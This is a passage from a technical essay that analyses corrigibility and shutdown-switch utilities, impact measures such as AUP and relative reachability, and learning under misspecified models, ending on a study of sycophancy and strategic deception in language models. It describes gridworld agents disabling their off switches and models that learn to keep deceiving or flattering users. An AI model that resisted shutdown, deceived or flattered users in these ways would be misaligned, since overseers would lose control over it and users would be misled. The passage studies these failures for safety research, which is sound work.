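$U_2$ has larger problems. It is defined as $-|k-k'|$, where $k$ and $k'$ are the chances the agent gives the switch of working before and after its move. The absolute value penalizes repairing a broken switch as heavily as breaking a working one. $U_2$ is also always 0, because of how the paper defines a working switch. A simulator $f$ gives the state that follows each move. The switch counts as working in state $S$ if, according to $f$, waiting and then receiving the human's "off" leads to a state in the shutdown set. But the paper defines the shutdown set as all the states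 that $f$ gives after an "off", from any starting state. If the cable is cut and the agent keeps running after an "off", that outcome is in the set too. So the switch counts as working in every state, and $k$ and $k'$ are always equal.

A designer could fix this by listing the shutdown states independently, as those in which the agent is actually off. $U_2$ would then track the agent's prediction of shutdown, which is only as accurate as $f$. Suppose the switch always works in $f$ but works only 70% of the time in reality. The agent waits, its predicted chance of shutdown stays at 1, and it fully satisfies Theorem 1, but it keeps running 30% of the time when the human presses the switch. Nayebi also uses Carey and Everitt's result to prove that the human benefits on average, but restates their obedience condition in terms of $f$. If the actions that the human tries to stop are worth −10 and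 stopping is worth 0, those cases average −3 rather than the 0 used in the proof.

### Do the error bounds cover a wrong simulator?

Nayebi's Theorem 2 allows for imperfect learning with two error terms. The first, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, is the largest difference, over all histories, between the agent's learned utility and the intended one. The second, $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$, is the gap in expected utility between the best policy and the agent's. The probability that the agent acts unasked, switches itself off, lies or scores below 0 on $U_4$ is at most $C(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$, where $C$ depends on the weights.

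Despite its name, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ does not measure errors in the agent's model of the world. The intended $U_2$ is defined by the agent's posterior, so an agent that computes its predictions flawlessly from a wrong $f$ makes no error by this measure. $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ comes closer because, if its expectations are real averages, it includes the utility the agent loses through lies or failed tasks caused by its false beliefs, although calculating it would require knowing $P_E$. It still doesn't capture the faulty switch, because the utility function depends on the prediction and not on the switch.

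One could redefine $U_2$ to use the switch's real chance of working and treat the agent's prediction as a learned estimate of it. An error of $e$ in that estimate would then add $\alpha_2e$ to $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$. Given the required order of the weights, $C$ is greater than $3/(2\alpha_2)$, so the bound on the failure probability would exceed $6e$. For any error above 1/6, including the 0.3 in the example, the bound would exceed 1 and be uninformative. Nayebi describes the remaining challenge as the ordinary machine-learning problem of estimating the five utilities accurately. For the switch, that means estimating how a physical device behaves in conditions that may rarely come up in training.

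The multi-step version has the same gap. The world changes according to a transition rule $P$, and no term compares $P$ with $f$. Shutdown succeeds because the rules move the game to the shutdown state if either player chooses "off". A "control meter" between 0 and 1 represents how much control people have lost, but the designer decides how far each action moves it, so a harmful action that the designer rated as harmless doesn't move it. Theorem 3 bounds the probability that the meter rises above $\lambda$ within $T$ rounds by $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. For ten rounds, this bound allows a 95% chance that the meter gets close to its maximum.

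The theorem's other conditions are also hard to meet. Each safety margin has to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for later rewards and $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights and $B\alpha_5$. One of the margins is smaller than $\alpha_4$, while $B_{\max}$ is more than four times $\alpha_4$, so $\gamma$ must be below 1/9. The agent must therefore value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. The appendix gets a limit of up to 1/3 by raising $\alpha_4$ alone, but the three higher weights have to stay above $\alpha_4$. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when $\gamma$ is larger, but this also reduces what the agent gains by behaving well in the current round.

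The bound on failures grows with the sum of $\gamma^{-t}$ over the rounds, which is a factor of 11,111 for $\gamma=0.1$ and five rounds. The guarantee of net benefit requires the worst average task utility among safe histories to be at least $B$. Since $B$ is the most the task can yield, every safe history would have to reach this maximum, and the formula then allows zero error.

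## Do impact measures count changes in the world or changes in the agent's predictions?

One of the five utilities in Nayebi's design rewards caution, which means leaving the predicted values of a set of other goals unchanged. This is an impact measure, a penalty meant to discourage an agent from making large changes that nobody requested. A robot carrying a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, but its designers cannot list everything it should leave alone. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the more ambitious hope that such penalties could stop a powerful AI system from drastically changing the world in pursuit of its goals.

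Most impact measures compare the state the agent has reached with a baseline state, which usually stands for what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract the difference from the task reward, so the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent reaches, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures the distance between them, and $\beta$ weights that distance. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and $d$ usually depends on what could happen next. Both have to be computed from a distribution, either $P_E$ or $P_A$.

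### Reachable states and attainable goals

Krakovna and her co-authors measure what the agent has put out of reach. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb E\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount of at most 1. Relative reachability is the average loss over the set $\mathcal S$ of all states:

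$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac1{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

Suppose a room has ten possible states, four of which require an intact vase, and there is no discount. Breaking the vase makes those four unreachable, so the penalty is 0.4. An agent that has found a route to only one of the four would calculate 0.1. An agent that expects the vase to survive a knock would predict no penalty.

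Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which can be random. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could get under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) compares each action with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

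$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,\qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The idea is that damage makes most goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. AUP also penalizes gains in ability. Otherwise, an agent that expected to be shut down could disable its off switch without penalty, since staying on only increases what it can achieve.

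$R$ and $Q_i$ are both defined in terms of the real transition function, so both formulas measure changes in what the world allows. When an agent has to estimate $R$ and $Q_i$, the formulas instead measure changes in what the agent believes the world allows.

### Three baselines

If the baseline is the starting state, the impact measure penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person. With this baseline, their agents took the dish off the belt.

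The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. An agent penalized for departing from this baseline has no reason to touch the sushi, but it may undo its own good work. In another grid, an agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Some agents took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

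Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, the agent no longer has a reason to put the vase back. But catching delayed effects requires simulating further into the future, both with and without the latest action, with the agent doing nothing afterward in either case.

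Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so a stepwise penalty would compare spilling coffee on the seats with a crash and would not penalize the driver for the spill.

### Gridworlds with a perfect model

Krakovna and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and deviation measure, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the undesired as 0. In the sushi grid, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, and relative reachability with the starting-state baseline lowered this to 0. In the vase grid, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, and discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline lowered this to 0. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability did well in both grids and in a third, where an agent with no penalty pushed a box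 into a corner and could not get it out.

The agents learned reachability from their own moves and assumed a state was unreachable until they had found a route to it. But the baseline state came from a perfect model of the environment, so the experiments show what incentives the penalty creates when an agent knows exactly what would have happened if it had not acted.

Turner and colleagues used five grids and 30 random auxiliary reward functions. Their agents learned the auxiliary $Q$-values over 6,000 episodes, acting at random for the first 4,000. Most of the agents they compared then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. The "model-free" agent relied only on learned values, including the value of doing nothing.

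| Agent | What it did wrong |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person, disabled the off switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Disabled the off switch, put the rescued vase back |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Disabled the off switch, stopped a pallet on its way to a person |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Put the rescued vase back |
| AUP, penalizing only losses | Disabled the off switch |
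| AUP, model-free | Disabled the off switch |
| AUP, stepwise baseline and perfect model | Nothing |

The model-free agent failed because it had two steps in which to disable the switch, not because its values were inaccurate. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, with the paper's discount of 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because $Q$ is calculated as if the agent will disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with being off would have given 250. Agents with a perfect model could simulate doing nothing for long enough to reach the shutdown.

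### SafeLife and later changes

Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The paper concluded that both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then applied AUP to SafeLife without using a simulator to calculate the penalty.

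Their agent explored at random for 100,000 steps to train an encoder that compressed its observations into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent learned the auxiliary $Q$-values over the next million steps. The researchers then froze those values and trained the agent on the penalized reward for about 3.9 million more. They compared it with an agent trained with the same algorithm, PPO, but no penalty. The tasks were to create or remove patterns of cells, and the task reward ignored the green cells that the agent was supposed to leave alone.

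| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with how they would have looked if the level had evolved without the agent. It measures change under $P_E$, which the researchers could calculate because they controlled the game. The penalty used in training came from the agent's own learned values. Training the agent to lower this penalty clearly reduced the real side effects, but by very different amounts. These results don't establish how much of the remaining damage came from errors in the learned values, since some of it may reflect a weak penalty or an auxiliary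 reward that had little to do with green cells. Turner and colleagues add that the values may miss effects far from the agent and the agent can still make serious mistakes while it is learning.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) changed the baseline again in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They reward the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks, but only those it could also have done after following a default policy from the start. They argue against the stepwise baseline with the example of an agent that has to leave a house to go to the store. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. A stepwise penalty penalizes the agent for opening the door whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. A baseline that runs from the start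 gives the agent a reason to close it.

This improves the door case, but a baseline that runs from the start also led agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Closing the door and putting the vase back both undo the agent's earlier effects, and people want only the first. The method learns its values for future tasks, but its algorithm draws the default policy's states from the environment's transition function. An agent outside a simulator would have to predict those states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the $Q$-values with scores from outside evaluators and adjusts the strength of the penalty according to the losses that actually occurred.

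### Whose probabilities define low impact?

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives an AI system the utility $U=u-\mu R$, where $u$ is a simple goal such as making paperclips, $R$ is a penalty for impact, and $\mu$ sets the penalty's weight. The baseline is a world where the AI never starts. The signal that turns it on passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failing, so the AI can compare the future given $X$ (the signal arrived) with the future given $\neg X$.

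They describe each possible world $w$ by the values $V_w$ of up to billions of miscellaneous variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

$$R=\max_w\big|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)\big|.$$

An AI that took over the world would probably disturb many of these variables.

The paper introduces $P$ as a prior over worlds, but later explains that the AI calculates $R$ with its own probability module, $P'$. The penalty therefore measures the difference between two of the AI's predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that the AI might change $P'$. For instance, if a designer carelessly defined $P'$ as the output of a particular box, someone could change the penalty by physically altering the box.

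They see the AI's limited foresight as an advantage because it helps separate inadvertent impacts from deliberate ones. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits, and that vote decides the election. The effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it, so it should not count as high impact. That seems right for the election, where nobody could have predicted the voter's choice. But the same formula gives no penalty to an AI that pours solvent into a river without knowing that solvents kill fish, even though a chemist could have predicted the deaths.

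Another of their penalties partly addresses this:

$$R=\mathbb E'\big(|P(g\mid X,b)-P(g\mid\neg X,b)|\big).$$

Here $P$ is what the AI would believe with unlimited computing power, $b$ is background information, $g$ is a future event, and $\mathbb E'$ is the AI's own expectation. Suppose the AI will divert a stream if it is turned on. This will either cause a flood or prevent one, and the AI considers the two equally likely because it cannot do the calculation needed to tell which. It puts the chance of a flood at 0.5 whether or not it is on, so the simpler formula gives a penalty of 0. With unlimited computing power, it would find a difference of 1 whether the diversion causes the flood or prevents it, so this formula gives a penalty of 1. This formula therefore penalizes the AI for uncertainty it is aware of, but the penalty is still 0 if the AI is certain that diverting the stream won't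 affect whether there is a flood.

Armstrong and Levinstein also deliberately use the difference between calculated and real impact. In their example, two AIs each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid that is heading for Earth. Each calculates its impact as if the other had never been turned on, in which case the laser would miss. Both therefore calculate a low impact, and together they deflect the asteroid.

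### A switch that may or may not work

Nayebi extends AUP to an agent that cannot observe the full state of the world. Let $b$ be the agent's belief about the state after its observation $O_A$, and let $b'$ be its belief after it has acted and the human has replied. There are $k$ auxiliary utilities between 0 and 1. Writing $m_i(b)$ for the average value of the $i$-th utility under belief $b$, the penalty is

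$$\frac{|m_1(b')-m_1(b)|+\dots+|m_k(b')-m_k(b)|}{k}.$$

The definition makes $b'$ depend on the history so far, the agent's move and the human's reply. The agent does not get a second observation $O_A$, but the reply can be evidence because the human has private observations.

The baseline also differs from AUP's. Nayebi defines inaction as leaving the state unchanged, so the belief after doing nothing is still $b$. The penalty therefore compares the agent's belief after acting with its belief before acting. Like the starting-state baseline, this can penalize the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. It can also penalize the agent for learning.

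Suppose the only auxiliary utility is 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't, using the repaired definition of a working switch. The switch works, but the agent gives this a probability of 0.5. The agent asks a human for permission to drill into a wall. The human can see an indicator light on the switch and says yes exactly when the light shows that the switch works. The human says yes, so the agent becomes certain that the switch works, and the penalty is 0.5 even though the switch hasn't changed.

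Now suppose the human agrees without mentioning the switch. The drill cuts the switch's cable, but the agent's simulator doesn't include the cable. The agent's belief therefore stays at 0.5 and the penalty is 0, even though the switch no longer works.

Learning can even hide damage that the agent foresees. Suppose the agent learns from the reply that the switch works, and correctly predicts a 0.5 chance that the drill will hit the cable. The reply raises the agent's belief from 0.5 to 1 and the drilling lowers it back to 0.5, so the penalty is 0.

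| Case | Belief that the switch works | Nayebi's penalty | Penalty if both beliefs include the reply | Actual effect on the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply shows that the switch works | 0.5, then 1 | 0.5 | 0 | None |
| The drill cuts a cable missing from the simulator | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Broken |
| The reply shows that the switch works, and the agent foresees a 0.5 risk from drilling | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Broken half the time |

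The fourth column shows a simple fix. The agent first takes the reply into account, then compares its predictions for drilling and not drilling. This is closer to the original AUP, which compares two actions from the same state. The fix gives sensible answers in the first and last cases, but it doesn't change the result for the missing cable, because both predictions come from the same faulty simulator.

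Nayebi's proof doesn't account for learning. Nayebi argues that waiting for the human never disables the switch, and concludes that the agent's predicted chance of a successful shutdown stays the same. But the human's reply can change that prediction even when the switch still works. Penalizing the agent for learning could also make its questions less useful, because it would score better if it phrased its request so that the human always said yes and the answer told it nothing.

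### Restraining plans and measuring damage

The best defence of a penalty based on predictions is that it is meant to shape plans. An agent chooses between actions by predicting their results, so a penalty can affect its choice only through those predictions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that work on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact and constrain behaviour, rather than as a standard for judging performance. On this view, if an agent knocks over a vase it couldn't see, that doesn't show that its penalty failed.

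The defence works well for deliberate seizures of power. An agent that seizes a power station to get more done must predict that it will then control the electricity. This changes what it expects to be able to achieve under many auxiliary rewards. Suppose the plan adds 5 to its task reward, and the penalty after scaling is 20. With $\lambda=0.5$, the weighted penalty is 10, so the agent expects to end up 5 worse off and leaves the station alone. An agent that greatly overestimates its chances also expects the penalty, so the penalty prevents attempts that would fail as well as those that would succeed.

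This requires the plan and the penalty to use the same predictions. It also requires a large enough penalty and auxiliary goals that extra power would affect. In SafeLife, the predictions could differ because the researchers froze the auxiliary values and then trained the policy for millions of further steps. During that time, the policy could in principle discover a new source of power without the frozen values reflecting it.

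A penalty calculated from the agent's model can miss unforeseen side effects, which are a large part of what people want impact measures to prevent. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) traces many such effects to gaps in the agent's model. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The robot didn't stop because its model didn't account for the mess, so a penalty calculated from that model would have been zero. Simulators have similar gaps, because designers build them too.

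Language-model agents may depend on someone else's description of what an action does. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface that lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive. Under the specification, these labels are advisory. An agent that trusted a false "read-only" label could delete a database and calculate an impact of zero.

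For insurance or an audit, it makes more sense to define impact by what happens in the environment. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) does this to price agents' actions. There, an action has a side effect if it changes the transition probabilities of some external component, such as a financial ledger, relative to a fixed null action, and the agent cannot easily reverse the change. The contract fixes the null action in advance so that the operator cannot later choose one that makes the action look better. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) instead defines an agent's expected harm by the agent's internal model. That suits questions about what the agent thought it was doing, but an insurer has to pay for damage whether or not the agent expected it. Applying the insurer's definition still requires an estimate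 of what would have happened under the null action, which comes from the insurer's own model, $P_M$.

Measurements of real damage can also improve an agent's later choices. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could grant favours to other teams, and some favours were traps that could harm an absent team. A penalty for harming the absent team reduced the share of trap favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The researchers also tested automatic checks that reported errors caused by the agents' earlier changes, and one version identified the exact code responsible. This feedback appears to have helped the agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so.

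## Does learning from experience make the agent's model accurate?

Many of the failures so far begin with an error in the agent's model, such as a simulator that leaves out a cable. A well-known theorem partly supports the idea that a good learner would soon correct such errors when events surprised it. However, the theorem doesn't cover all the predictions needed to show that $P_A$ would come to match $P_E$ with enough experience.

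### Merging of opinions

Blackwell and Dubins proved the theorem in 1962, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies it to agents. Suppose that whenever the agent gives an event probability 0, the event's real probability is also 0. Then as the history $h_t$ of observations grows, the largest disagreement about any future event $B$ shrinks to zero, with real probability 1:

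$$\sup_B\big|P_A(B\mid h_t)-P_E(B\mid h_t)\big|\to0.$$

The agent must not rule out anything that can happen. Realizability guarantees this through the earlier bound, $P_E(B)\le P_A(B)/w_\mu$, where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment.

The condition also applies to patterns in infinite sequences, so it is stricter than it looks. An agent that is certain a coin is fair gives some probability to every finite sequence of tosses, but probability 0 to the coin landing heads 60% of the time in the long run. If the coin does land heads 60% of the time, the agent will keep predicting heads with probability 0.5 forever.

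Predictions about the next few steps can converge under a weaker condition. An agent with a uniform prior over the coin's bias also gives probability 0 to a bias of exactly 0.6, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its estimate for the next toss still approaches 0.6.

Learning can also be fast. Suppose the world is deterministic and the agent always predicts the outcome it considers most likely. Each mistake at least halves the probability that the agent's prior assigns to the history so far, and this probability can't fall below $w_\mu$. With $w_\mu=1/1000$, the agent can make at most nine mistakes. But this bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen or how much harm they do, and one of them may be about the stop button's cable.

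No learner can predict well in every world, because for any learner there is a sequence that always continues in whichever way the learner considers less likely.

### Actions the agent never tries

For an acting agent, the theorem covers only the results of the actions the agent takes. If the agent follows policy $\pi$ and its model meets the condition, $V_A(\pi)-V_E(\pi)$ goes to zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* warns that this does not make $\pi$ a good policy, because the agent might not learn the value of actions it does not take.

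Suppose an agent knows from long experience that action a succeeds with probability 0.6. It believes that b succeeds with probability 0.4, but the true probability is 0.9. It never tries b, so it loses 0.3 each time, even though a succeeds as often as it expects. In the earlier breakdown of an agent's loss, experience removes the last bracket, $V_A(a)-V_E(a)$, but can leave the first, $V_E(b)-V_A(b)$, unchanged.

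An agent that overrates an action will try it and discover the mistake, but an agent that underrates one may never try it. *Unintended Consequences* gives an example of each. In the first, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. People start breeding cobras to collect the money, some of the cobras escape, and the actual utility is −5. The governor's model cannot explain the extra snakes, so he revises it and withdraws the bounty.

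In the other example, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. According to its model, the ritual is worth 9 and skipping it is worth 0. Every sunrise fits the model. The paper calls this a steady state, meaning that the action is optimal given the agent's beliefs, even counting the value of information, and its results leave those beliefs unchanged. Skipping the ritual once would refute the tribe's model, but the tribe is certain of the model, so it expects to learn nothing by skipping.

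An agent that overrates a disastrous action may discover its mistake only by taking that action. An agent that has never disabled its stop button could believe almost anything about what would happen if it did, and we can't infer from its good record that this belief is accurate. If its circumstances change and disabling the button starts to look attractive, the agent will rely on a prediction it has never tested.

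### Dogmatic priors

The tribe gave the truth no probability to begin with, but realizability might not have saved it. Leike and Hutter (2015) show this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They study AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which gives positive weight to every computable environment.

Take any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and any such mixture $\xi$. Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, it gives a reward of 0 for ever, which they call hell. They then build a new mixture,

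$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. (The weights in such a mixture may sum to less than 1.) The new mixture still gives positive weight to every computable environment.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, hell keeps about 99% of the weight. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent expects at most about 0.0099 from deviating. It therefore sticks to $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it, even if another policy would really earn 1.

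If the true environment is computable and produces observations indefinitely, this agent meets the condition of the merging theorem, and its predictions about following $\pi$ become accurate. Only its belief about deviating from $\pi$ is wrong, and it never tests that belief. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable policy, some prior makes AIXI's performance almost equal to that policy's in every environment.

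Nobody is likely to choose such a prior by accident, but the construction shows that giving the truth some weight is not enough. The prior must also leave the agent willing to explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests adding exploration, for instance through Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Eventually it acts on a hypothesis without hell and learns that deviating is harmless. The drawback is that the agent has to try actions it considers almost certainly catastrophic, and some of them may actually be catastrophic.

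### The best-fitting wrong model

Exploration can lead an agent to the right hypothesis only if the agent can represent it. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) study what happens to economic agents who can't represent the right hypothesis. They describe the true environment and the agent's model of it separately.

They measure how badly a hypothesis $\theta$ fits by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For an action $x$ with possible results $y$, this is

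$$D_x(\theta)=\sum_y P_E(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P_E(y\mid x)}{P_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

It is zero if the hypothesis is right about $x$, and infinite if the hypothesis rules out something that can happen. The overall misfit weights each action by how often the agent takes it, $\sigma(x)$:

$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x\sigma(x)\,D_x(\theta).$$

This measure follows from Bayes' rule. Over $t$ observations, the odds between two hypotheses shift towards the one with the smaller $K$ by a factor of roughly $e^{t\,\Delta K}$, where $\Delta K$ is the difference between their $K$ values. In the end, only the hypotheses with the smallest $K$ keep any weight.

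A Berk–Nash equilibrium consists of a pattern of behaviour $\sigma$ and a belief such that the behaviour is optimal given the belief, and the belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses $\theta$ that minimize $K(\sigma,\theta)$. Actions the agent never takes have no weight in $K$, so the data don't restrict its beliefs about them.

Suppose an assistant can do each task alone or ask its supervisor first. It can represent only two hypotheses, and both are wrong.

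| | Success alone | Success after asking | Misfit when working alone | Misfit when asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6 | 0.8 | | |
| The supervisor gets in the way | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.023 | 0.335 |
| The assistant is unreliable | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.192 | 0.092 |

If the assistant works alone, the first hypothesis fits the results better. Under that hypothesis, working alone is the better choice, so the assistant keeps working alone. After 100 tasks, typical results favour this hypothesis by more than 20 million to 1, although asking would have raised the success rate from 0.6 to 0.8. If the assistant had started by asking, the second hypothesis would have fit better, and the assistant would have kept asking. Both patterns are Berk–Nash equilibria.

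Unlike the tribe, this assistant sees evidence against its model, since it expects to succeed 70% of the time and succeeds only 60% of the time. But its other hypothesis predicts 30%, which fits worse. Exploration may not help. If the assistant asks its supervisor on one task in ten, it will see asking succeed 80% of the time when its model predicts 40%. Yet the first hypothesis still fits the whole record better, and the assistant would have to ask on more than 41% of its tasks to switch to the other. Esponda and Pouzo make the general point that the beliefs of an agent with a misspecified model can stay wrong, and depend on its own actions, even if it never stops experimenting.

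Thompson sampling helps against a dogmatic prior but does not cure misspecification. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses a problem with two actions and two wrong models, and finds that Thompson sampling can settle on either of two self-confirming outcomes, each with a definite probability, so two identical assistants could end up with opposite beliefs about the same supervisor.

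A wrong model doesn't always lead to bad choices. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, people decide how hard to work under a progressive income tax. Those who mistake their average tax rate for their marginal rate (the rate on the next bit of income) work too much. But people who wrongly believe that the marginal rate is the same at every income still estimate it correctly around their own income, so they work exactly the right amount.

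If the agent's behaviour settles down, it must settle on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but it may never settle. In an example from *Unintended Consequences*, an agent can go left or right, and either choice succeeds 50% of the time. The agent is certain that one choice succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but does not know which. Whenever it keeps going right, it sees a 50% success rate, concludes that left must be the better choice, and switches. The same then happens on the left, so it keeps switching for ever.

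To cover such cases, Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, define a larger set of actions, each of which is optimal under some belief that best fits the results of actions from the same set. They show that every action an agent takes infinitely often belongs to the largest such set, though that set may also contain actions the agent eventually stops taking.

An agent might also suspect that all its hypotheses are wrong. *Unintended Consequences* models this by having the agent estimate how likely each action is to reveal something unforeseen and how valuable that would be. Such an agent looks for surprises mainly when its known options are poor, so a tribe that is content with its ritual might never skip it. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, studies players who treat their models as approximations and therefore choose cautiously.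 More informative feedback reduces the number of possible steady states, but greater aversion to uncertainty does not consistently do so.

### Sycophancy and deception as learned mistakes

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use this theory to explain why language models go on misbehaving after training meant to stop it. They begin with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. A model can agree with a mistaken user, who approves with probability $p_S$, or correct the user, who approves with probability $p_H$. The hypotheses it can represent all have the form

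$$P_\theta(\text{approval}\mid\text{agree})=\theta,\qquad P_\theta(\text{approval}\mid\text{correct})=1-\theta.$$

It therefore cannot represent users who like both agreement and honesty. If it agrees a fraction $\pi_S$ of the time, the best-fitting value is

$$\theta^*=\pi_S\,p_S+(1-\pi_S)(1-p_H).$$

Suppose users approve of agreement 70% of the time and of corrections 90% of the time. A model that always agrees will learn that $\theta=0.7$, infer that corrections would win approval only 30% of the time, and keep agreeing. It would have to correct users more than a third of the time before it stopped believing that agreeing wins more approval. Xu and colleagues prove what happens for every combination of approval rates, and the main cases follow.

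| Approval rates | Agent with an accurate model | Agent with the restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections above 0.5, agreement below | Corrects | Corrects |
| Agreement above 0.5, corrections below | Agrees | Agrees |
| Both above 0.5 | Does whichever wins more approval | Can settle on either |
| Both below 0.5 | Does whichever wins more approval | Can alternate without settling |

They conclude that honesty has to win approval more than half the time and agreement less than half, and that rewarding honesty more than agreement is not enough. The threshold is one half because they assume the two probabilities add up to 1, and a different restriction on the model's beliefs would move it. They apply the same equations to hallucination, with fluent falsehoods in place of agreement.

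The model of strategic deception restricts what the agent can believe about the risk of being caught. In the version tested, the agent gets a reward of 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception, and −100 for deception that is caught. It therefore prefers deception if it believes the chance of being caught is below 0.45. Suppose the real chance is 0.8, so deception loses 60 on average. An agent that can only believe in chances between 0 and 0.1 will learn 0.1, the closest it can get to the truth. It expects an average of 80 from deception, so it deceives forever. An agent limited to chances between 0.9 and 1 is always honest. As long as the real chance is above 0.45, its exact value does not affect which behaviours the theory allows.

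Xu and colleagues conclude that both honesty and deception are rationalizable for an agent that can believe anything from 0.1 to 0.6. While the agent is honest, it gathers no evidence about getting caught, so an optimistic belief remains consistent with its data. But this result shows only that the theory cannot rule out recurring deception. A Bayesian agent that cares only about immediate payoffs and remembers everything would deceive until its estimate rose above 0.45, then stop. Since honesty brings no new evidence, it would have no reason to start again.

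### What the experiments test

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They did not train the models further. At each step, the prompt listed the model's ten latest choices and the resulting rewards, and the model had to learn from this record.

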